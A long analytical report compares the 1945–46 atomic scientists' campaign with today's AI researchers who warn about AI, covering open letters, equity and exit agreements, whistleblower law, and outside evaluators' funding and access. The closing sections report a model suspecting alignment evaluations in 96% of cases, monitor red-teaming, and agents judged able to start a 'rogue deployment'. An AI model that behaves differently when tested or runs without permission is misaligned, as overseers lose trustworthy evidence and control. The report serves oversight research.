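The bill also divided junior scientists from their leaders. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found it acceptable, while many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Herbert Anderson, a physicist at Los Alamos, wrote to a colleague that his confidence in these leaders was shaken. Other Los Alamos scientists were more willing to trust Oppenheimer, who had let them discuss their work freely with one another during the war.

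The local associations joined to form the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. Only six of the 23 delegates in its Washington office that November were 35 or older. About a thousand scientists had begun to organise after Hiroshima, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Message*. *Nuclear Protest Movements* puts the Federation's membership at some 3,000 at its height. Briggle writes in *Federation of American Scientists* that the wider movement was a minority of US scientists, but that roughly 90% of the Manhattan Project's scientists supported the Federation's mission. Legislators seeking first-hand knowledge would therefore mostly have met its supporters.

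Universities gave the movement a base. Many project scientists returned to the University of Chicago, where the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* began in 1945 under Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report. According to the Nuclear Museum, the university's president, Robert Hutchins, gave $1,000 of his own money and $9,000 of the university's for a conference on nuclear weapons and the new magazine. In 1946 Albert Einstein announced an Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money for the movement. Its members promised to explain "the simple facts of atomic energy" to their fellow citizens (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021).

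People who had never worked on the project could also help explain the bomb. In the autumn of 1945, nine young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania worked out and published details of how it functioned, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. Their work, to which the War Department objected, showed that outsiders could learn a great deal without access to secrets.

The campaign succeeded at home. Labour unions, farmers and women's organisations supported the scientists, and Truman stopped backing the bill. Scientists then spent much of November and December teaching nuclear physics to a Senate committee. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, sponsored a replacement bill, which Truman signed as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. Five civilian commissioners took over from the Army the following January, although Congress had added a committee to represent the armed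 forces. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gives the scientists much of the credit, while Briggle thinks their influence is hard to measure.

The atomic scientists failed to get international control of nuclear weapons, the goal they cared about most. The United States took a plan to the United Nations, but the Soviet Union opposed it and the talks ended in deadlock. The scientists could influence a vote in Congress far more easily than they could influence the Soviet government.

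### Government money and security clearances

The scientists had escaped the Army's control, but many still relied on the government for laboratories and research money. The new Atomic Energy Commission ran national laboratories and paid for fellowships. In May 1949 the Federation of American Scientists held an emergency meeting about a political attack on the fellowships. When Congress agreed to create the National Science Foundation a year later, the federation welcomed the money but complained that the law reflected Cold War suspicions throughout.

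Officials had more direct control through security clearances. From 1947, scientists who had been active in the movement found it harder to get the clearances their work required, Drueding reports. The House Committee on Un-American Activities spent years pursuing Edward Condon, the physicist who had advised McMahon's committee, but proved nothing against him. The movement's members began to separate scientific facts from political opinions in their statements. By 1950, political pressure and a shortage of money had largely ended the campaign. The Federation survived, but by 1969 its annual budget was about $7,000.

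Oppenheimer had been much more cautious than the protesters. He declined to oppose the use of the bomb on Japanese cities, supported the May-Johnson bill and preferred to advise the government in private. He later advised against building the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance, which cut him off from secret information and ended his role as a government adviser. He still had an income because he kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Briggle argues that the ruling weakened scientists' political influence in general, because it attacked their reputation for trustworthiness and independence.

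A university post was useful to a critic because it protected their salary, even though it could not preserve their access to secret information. Academic physicists played a large part in later efforts to limit nuclear tests and missile defences, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*.

### How AI researchers compare

Hansen thinks AI developers should follow the Chicago scientists, who accepted that nobody could undo a discovery but still tried to regulate its effects. Michael Posner is gloomier in NYU Stern's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (2026). He writes that the Manhattan Project's scientists understood the risks better than anyone but had no power to impose limits, and that AI researchers are now raising similar alarms. Posner's description fits the summer of 1945, when the petition was filed away, but Hansen's advice makes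 more sense given what happened in 1946, when the scientists could speak and helped to change a law.

*Narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories* likens the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Szilard and Fermi. Szilard is a reasonable choice, but Fermi is a poor one, because he sat on the panel that recommended using the bomb and later accepted the May-Johnson bill.

The table compares the scientists of 1945–46 with researchers who work on the most advanced AI today.

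| | Atomic scientists | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The Army's project, then often a university | Usually a company |
| Ownership stake | None in the bomb | Often shares in the developer |
| Secrecy | Criminal law | Mainly contracts and company rules |
| University career | Many had one to resume | Possible, but usually for much less pay |
| Agreement | Wide on the danger, little on using the bomb | Little on how large the danger is |

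The end of the war gave the atomic scientists an occasion to leave. Franck and colleagues had expected them to scatter to "many colleges and research institutions" in peacetime, and many did. Work at AI companies has no such end date, and most researchers who leave universities for industry stay there for years. Atomic scientists could often leave at the same time as their colleagues, but an AI researcher who wants independence usually has to give up a well-paid job while colleagues stay.

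A researcher who owns shares in an AI company may lose a large part of their savings if their warning leads to strict regulation. The atomic scientists did not face this risk. Szilard held the patent on the nuclear reactor jointly with Fermi but never made money from it, according to Gest. However, an AI researcher who has already sold valuable shares can afford to resign, which a junior chemist in 1945 might not have been able to do.

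AI researchers are freer to warn while still employed than the atomic scientists were. Common Dreams finds the two cases strikingly similar because insiders were among the first to raise the alarm in both, but notes that wartime secrecy suppressed the atomic scientists' dissent. Roughly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Company secrecy restricts the evidence they can give more than the opinions they can express. Secrecy about evidence matters more for an unreleased AI model than it did for the bomb after Hiroshima, when anyone could see what it had done to a city.

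Disagreement among experts also makes the AI warnings easier to dismiss. Szilard and Oppenheimer gave Congress different advice about the May-Johnson bill, but neither doubted that a single bomb could destroy a city. AI researchers disagree about the danger itself. Some leading researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or 20%, and others much higher, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, has rejected the extinction warning. If he is right, AI researchers feel the same sense of duty as the atomic scientists did, but without comparable knowledge of the danger.

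### Warning before the event

Most atomic scientists organised only after the United States had used the bomb, while AI researchers are warning about a catastrophe that has not happened and may never happen. But the events of 1945 do not support the simple rule that the public listens to experts only after a disaster.

Franck's committee and about 150 petitioners issued their warnings before Hiroshima. Because the Army kept those warnings secret, nobody can know whether the public would have listened. Between August and October the public learned about the bomb, and the scientists became freer to speak and in many cases changed employers. These changes came so close together that it is impossible to tell how much each one helped the scientists warn the public.

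After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the scientists' associations kept quiet for two months and went public only when Congress took up a bill they wanted to stop. They also warned of an arms race, which was still to come in 1946, but they failed to prevent it even though everyone knew what the weapon could do. Their main success was on a narrower question that Congress was about to decide, whether civilians or the military would control atomic energy.

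The atomic scientists could ask citizens to write to their representatives that week about the May-Johnson bill. AI researchers could copy that part of the campaign without waiting for a disaster. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that the researcher's warning does not tell people what to do about the danger. The complaint applies less to the July letter, whose signers asked the US government to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. But that request is still less definite than a bill with a number and a date for the vote.

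## Who warns about AI today, and what they risk

Many people who warn about AI build it for a living, or used to. Others have spent their careers in universities. The two groups are easiest to compare in open letters, because most signatories list an employer.

### Who signed the main letters

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop deep learning. Executives from Google and Microsoft also signed, but none from Meta did, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the statement.

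In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked the companies to let staff criticise them. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

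Company employees signed the two most relevant letters of 2026. Early in the year, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting their competitor Anthropic in a dispute with the US Defense Department over how the department could use AI. In July, employees of several companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research.

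| Letter | Signatories counted | University | Company | Both or other | Employer unknown | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, 2023 (AI scientists only) | 118 | 63 | 48 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | 13 | – | 5 | – | 8 | 6 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | 134,015 | – | – | – | 134,015 | – |
| Google and OpenAI staff, early 2026 | over 450 | 0 | all | 0 | 0 | about half |
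| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,134 | 0 | 1,134 | 0 | 0 | 267 |

The first row is a hand count of the first 118 people whom the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* labelled as AI scientists on 31 May 2023. The count uses the employer each person listed and groups one public research institute with the universities. Five people listed both a company and a university. The statement lists famous people first, so the 118 are not a random sample.

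The eight people in the second row with no known employer had left the companies they were warning about, and the letter does not give their new jobs. The figures for 2025 come from the Future of Life Institute, whose total does not separate researchers from the general public. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists five Nobel laureates, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the actor Stephen Fry among the first signatories in 2025. The figures for early 2026 come from Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic*, which reports almost 400 signatories from Google.

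*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories from the day the letter appeared in July 2026. The list included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere. More people signed later.

Universities are absent from the last two rows of the table because those letters were for company employees, so their absence does not show that professors have stopped warning. The 2023 statement was open to both groups, and 53% of the scientists counted were at universities and 41% at companies.

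Some of those academics had closer ties to companies than their listed employer shows. Hinton is listed as an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, but he had left Google only that month, after ten years there. Scott Aaronson is listed under the University of Texas, though he was on leave to work at OpenAI. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan signed in 2023 as professors at Berkeley, and in July 2026 as vice-presidents at Meta and Google.

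### When the employer agrees

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had officially endorsed the July letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). Most signatories were therefore publicly agreeing with their employer when they signed.

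About 24% of them still withheld their names. About half did so in the letter supporting Anthropic, as did 46% in the Right to Warn letter, which criticised the signatories' own employers. All four current OpenAI employees who signed that letter were anonymous. Employees may feel safer using their names when the company approves, but these letters also differed in subject, and a person is less conspicuous among a thousand signatories than among 13.

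Meta is a better test because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed the July letter the day it became public. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), he argued that preaching AI doom and centralising regulation was the greater danger. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed anyway. A senior scientist can evidently contradict the chief executive in public, at least to support a mild request. Junior employees, who are easier to replace, may have less freedom.

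Most employees did not sign the open letter. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes estimates by the researcher Andrew Trask that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Trask's staff numbers come from LinkedIn and include people in sales and administration. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid or not seen the letter in time, so the percentages don't show how many were afraid to sign.

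A letter that people at competing companies can all sign also has to be cautious. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI's abilities could grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but it never mentions extinction. The policy specialist Peter Wildeford told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, 2026) that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

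Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, objected that the letter played down the danger. He compared its authors to engineers who praise a bridge's effect on commuting while disagreeing about whether its chance of collapsing is small or very large. Mowshowitz defends the vague wording as necessary to get so many prominent people to sign.

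Some signatories said more in personal comments beside the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Both used their names. Such comments are better evidence of what individual employees believe than the letter is, but only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left one.

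### What researchers in each sector believe

Few surveys compare what company and university researchers think about the risks of AI. In one, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 US-based AI experts in 2024, most of them found through conferences. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Pew did not treat the experts as a random sample, and the question was about trust in companies rather than how dangerous AI is.

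The best-known survey on the danger itself was run in 2022 by the research group AI Impacts. It asked machine learning researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 of them (17%) replied. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). That figure combines researchers in industry and academia. Because most of those asked didn't reply, it could be too high or too low, depending on whether worried people were more likely to answer.

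Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reports that 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

The gap cannot show how working for Anthropic affects a person's views, because its staff differ from the public in other ways that could produce a gap on their own. They know more about the technology, and some have seen the company's unreleased models. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply for a job there, and many employees own shares that would gain value if progress were rapid. The question was also about what AI will be able to do, not whether it will be dangerous.

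Comparing company researchers with university researchers of similar age and training would remove much of the difference in knowledge. Asking the same people before and after they move to a company would be better, since it would show whether their opinions changed after the move. A change might still come from what they had learned at the company.

Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that at AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is one employee's impression, but if it is true, a large stake in a company does not stop people from worrying about its products.

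### Hinton's departure from Google

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, aged 75, and began to warn that AI might become more intelligent than people and escape their control. He wrote that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google. He also said that Google had acted very responsibly, after some readers of the *New York Times* report on his departure took it as a protest against the company.

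Hinton did not need a contractual ban to hold back. An employee who gives an interview about the dangers of AI knows that journalists will connect the remarks with the employer's products, and may soften them out of loyalty or to spare colleagues. Outsiders rarely see this restraint, because the employee never says anything the company could object to.

Hinton also had less to lose than most researchers. He was near the end of his career, had a university title to return to and was famous enough that people would listen whoever employed him. His case shows why a researcher might want to leave before speaking, but it is weak evidence about whether a younger researcher with a mortgage could afford to.

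Jacob Coxon was in a more ordinary position. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he signed the July letter. About six weeks later he announced that he was resigning and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Nolan, he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing because they trusted no competitor to be as careful.

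Two current Anthropic employees, Marks and Evan Hubinger, publicly supported some of what he had written. Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. So some employees can speak bluntly without resigning. But their opinions were close to concerns that Anthropic's leaders had expressed, and neither man needed to reveal a confidential test result to express them.

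### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the company shares or similar rights they had already earned as part of their pay.

The secrecy clause affected outsiders as well as the people who signed. When a former employee says nothing, a journalist or legislator may conclude that there is nothing to report. If the employee cannot mention the agreement, outsiders cannot tell whether the employee is satisfied or legally obliged to keep quiet.

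Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of OpenAI's policy team who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. The *New York Times* put the equity he was risking at about $1.7 million, which Kokotajlo said was about 85% of his family's net worth. A company can silence most people by threatening a loss that large, without taking them to court.

Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision allowing this should not have existed, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. The company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

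The threat had therefore worked without OpenAI carrying it out, and public attention ended it within days. Kokotajlo's refusal mattered, but so did other people's willingness to leak confidential documents to a reporter.

The Right to Warn letter followed in June. Kokotajlo and the other signatories wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", as The Hill reported. According to a summary on the website AI for Less Suffering, they asked companies not to forbid criticism about risks, to provide an anonymous way to report concerns and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of raising the problem have failed.

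The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee might be wrong about the danger or might publish details that help an attacker or a competitor. But a company that refuses it can receive every complaint, do nothing, and keep the evidence from the public.

### Shares, visas and access

Exit agreements affect people who leave, but employees who stay may worry about equity they have not yet earned, which they would usually lose along with their jobs. The sums at stake have grown since 2024. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the offer price valued it at around $1.5 trillion, based on the Associated Press's figures for the first day's trading.

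A public listing could discourage employees from warning about AI at first and make warning easier later. The share price responds to bad news every day, so an employee who reveals a safety problem may reduce their own wealth and that of colleagues within hours. But employees can eventually sell their shares and afford to resign, though companies often make them wait several months before selling.

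Foreign employees can lose their right to stay in the country as well as money. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa who loses their job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Many people with US doctorates in AI come from abroad, so the rule could affect a large part of the workforce. No good estimate exists of how many stay silent because of it. Some do speak out, including Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who supported the July letter under his own name and explicitly "as a foreign national".

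Anyone who leaves also loses access to unreleased models, internal test results and the colleagues who could explain them. A worried employee therefore has a reason to stay and try to change decisions from inside, and that reason gets stronger as the models become more dangerous. Coxon rejected this argument for staying when he asked colleagues whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

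Anonymity reduces several of these risks. The organisers of the July letter checked the identities even of signatories whose names they did not publish. But an anonymous employee cannot testify in public, and listeners cannot judge the person's expertise or motives. Anonymous warnings work better for showing how many employees share a concern than for convincing a sceptic that a particular model is unsafe.

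### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models to prevent certain employees from reporting a serious danger or to punish them for doing so. The protection extends to reports about lawful activities if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that those activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

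| Law | Whom it protects | Whom they can tell | Does it protect going public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents | State attorney general, federal authorities, some people inside the company | No |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against investors | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | No |
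| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders and others who report breaches of certain EU laws | Internal channels and public authorities | In limited cases |

An engineer outside the safety teams who sees an alarming result may have no protection under SB 53. The law also doesn't protect someone who takes the result to a newspaper. It provides the anonymous channel that the Right to Warn signatories asked for, but not the protection they wanted when every other route has failed.

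US federal law has no general protection for people who report dangerous but legal AI development. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to cover reports of AI security weaknesses and serious dangers to the public, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. Older laws help in some cases. A 2016 law, for example, lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime.

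More AI workers gain the older protections when their companies list on the stock market. Nolan points out that companies must tell investors about their risks, possibly including existential ones, before they sell shares. An employee of a listed developer who reasonably believes the company has deceived investors about safety can report this under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The law would be less useful to an employee whose company had disclosed the danger honestly and carried on.

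The European Union applies its whistleblower directive to breaches of its AI Act from 2 August 2026, and the EU's AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. The directive protects people who go public if authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. It protects more kinds of people than SB 53, but they must be reporting a breach of the law. Its reach is also limited because most researchers on the leading American models work outside the EU, including those at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London.

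### When company leaders warn

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has access to nearly everything the company knows and has no manager to fear. In January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he named AI companies themselves as a major risk because they control data centres, have the most expertise and can influence millions of users. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI's abilities to improve more slowly. He also conceded that Anthropic chooses what its risk reports "include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete.

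In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and outlined a law that would limit how fast AI could improve itself. The same day, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model, as reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). One reason to take these statements seriously is that they gave regulators and competitors arguments to use against his own company.

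Warnings about AI can also help Anthropic. A claim that a product may be too powerful to control also implies that it is very powerful. Amodei writes that many recruits chose the company for its responsible practices, and that customers sometimes respond in the same way. Regulation can help too. Anthropic has already begun to work with outside evaluators inside the company, so a law requiring them would raise costs more for a competitor that had none. Huxiu reports that some critics saw the July letter in a similar light, as an attempt by leading companies to change the rules after losing ground.

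A warning can be true even if it serves the speaker's interests, so Anthropic could profit from a law and still be right that the public needs it. A leader's sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than his writing, and a training delay is a sacrifice, though it may be a small one. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, estimated that the delay of at least six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

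Those forecasters think Amodei's warning is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China, and that AI research should pause as soon as possible. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that a good outcome is likely if companies do their jobs well.

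Marketing does not easily explain the warnings of critics like these, who have no model to sell and demand more than Amodei does. It better explains what Amodei leaves out. A chief executive is unlikely to recommend a remedy that would close the company, even if the evidence supports it, and none of the five headings in Amodei's proposed law covers protection for employees who disagree with him. The AI Futures Project can recommend such a remedy partly because its head, Kokotajlo, gave up his access to OpenAI's models but kept his right to criticise the company.

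The public seems to share the critics' suspicion of companies. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts (Leodex, *Anthropic Survey*). The question was about decisions rather than warnings, and people may believe a company that admits a danger more readily than one that denies it. But a legislator who wants to persuade voters that a model is dangerous would still do better to quote someone outside the company that made it.

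## Outside evaluators and what companies let them see

People outside a company can judge an unreleased model only if the company shows it to them. A few organisations now do this work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Epoch AI, which counts notable models and AI chips, also tests what models can do. University groups and an international panel of scientists work mostly from public information.

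### Staff and budgets

AISI, founded in November 2023, calls itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding. It has studied more than 30 leading AI systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some of its senior staff came from companies whose models it tests, including Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind.

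Taxpayers fund the institute, so no developer can cut its budget. But it is part of a government department, and the government has made AI central to its plans for economic growth. A warning that frightened off investors would be awkward for ministers. AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with one of the largest developers.

METR is much smaller. Its website lists 27 technical and six operations staff, besides its leadership and policy team. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes METR's first large grant, worth about $17 million. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. That is about $2 million per employee, so METR probably finds it harder to recruit suitable people than to raise money.

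Many people qualified to evaluate AI systems work at AI companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI. People also leave evaluation organizations for the industry. Tamay Besiroglu, who led the compute study discussed earlier, left Epoch AI in 2025 to co-found Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks to AI developers. An evaluator who hopes to make a similar move has a reason not to offend future employers or customers.

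The panel behind the International AI Safety Report has wide political backing but no special access to models. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries have nominated advisers. AISI provides the secretariat. The panel reviews existing evidence and does not run its own tests, so it has less to review when companies publish less.

### Money from companies and their investors

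METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units of text that developers charge customers for. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) values these tokens at millions of dollars and argues that an evaluator who takes them is not independent. METR cannot pay salaries with the tokens, but it uses them for its research and would have to buy them or do less research if the companies stopped supplying them.

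METR's ban covers employees but not investors. Its donors include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. It has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early Anthropic investor. Gyges also points to $10 million that METR received from a programme at RAND, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors also invested in Anthropic, funded the programme. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof.

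Epoch AI relies on Coefficient Giving far more openly. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more since 2022, and the listed amounts total about $50 million. Coefficient Giving provided $47.8 million of that, or 96%, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI would probably have to shrink if it lost Coefficient Giving, though it could replace any of its other donors.

These donors might want Anthropic's shares to rise, but many funded AI safety research before the company existed. Shared beliefs are probably a stronger tie than profit. Gyges notes that Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and that several prominent METR employees came from Coefficient Giving. People who have worked together for years and agree about the main dangers may miss the same problems, even if none of them is protecting an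 investment.

Epoch AI also does paid work for developers. Its list of clients and partners includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't show how much each paid. Epoch AI says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should own no equity in the company they judge. That standard would disqualify Epoch AI from evaluating any developer whose shares it held.

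Anthropic's choice of evaluators is also open to question. Besides METR, it named the consulting firm Accenture, a commercial partner that helps businesses adopt Anthropic's Claude models. Accenture therefore has more to lose from a damaging report than METR does.

### How OpenAI paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, shows why it matters how soon an evaluator discloses its funding. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, far more than any earlier model. Few people knew at the time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing this sooner, and admitted that it should have been more open, including with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

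OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI withheld some of the solutions so that it could run its own check. Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated. But readers in December 2024 did not know about the risk, so they could not take it into account.

OpenAI has remained involved. Epoch AI's list for 2026 includes an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI and a tool for checking answers to open problems. Epoch AI also evaluated a Google DeepMind mathematics system on FrontierMath that year. Having competing clients makes it less dependent on either, but it still earns money from companies whose models it ranks.

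### What each level of access reveals

Anyone can test a released model through its public interface, usually for a fee. Testers can learn how often it makes mistakes or follows dangerous requests, but they often cannot see its full written reasoning. They may also underestimate how much the model can achieve inside the company, which may run it with far more compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that companies run their models with 10,000 times more compute than outsiders do.

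Open weights let researchers look for signs of deception in a model's internal computations, remove its safeguards to see what it can do without them, and repeat another team's experiment on exactly the same model. The developer cannot take back a copy once someone has downloaded it. But the strongest models are usually closed, and AISI found that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity.

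Early access lets evaluators test a closed model before its release, when the developer can still fix a problem or delay the launch. AISI used its early tests to follow changes across several models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, AISI warned that several of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). Developers commonly monitor agents by using one model to read another's actions and written reasoning, and to stop it before it does harm.

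One of AISI's tests also shows a limit of early access. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Evaluators then need records of the model's ordinary work, which only the developer has.

Evaluators with internal access can examine the company as well as its product. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses that nobody could have found through the public interface, because the monitoring systems run inside the companies.

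For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made such a deployment hard to shut down.

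### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its most detailed investigation, METR examined whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about half a year's work for one person. METR interviewed about 15 employees, and Anthropic provided internal data on training compute, staff numbers and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or to the unreleased models.

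METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether an answer is right. The main public evidence for it is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
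| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

At a pace of 1.9, Anthropic would have made nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year. According to METR, the lower figure of 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

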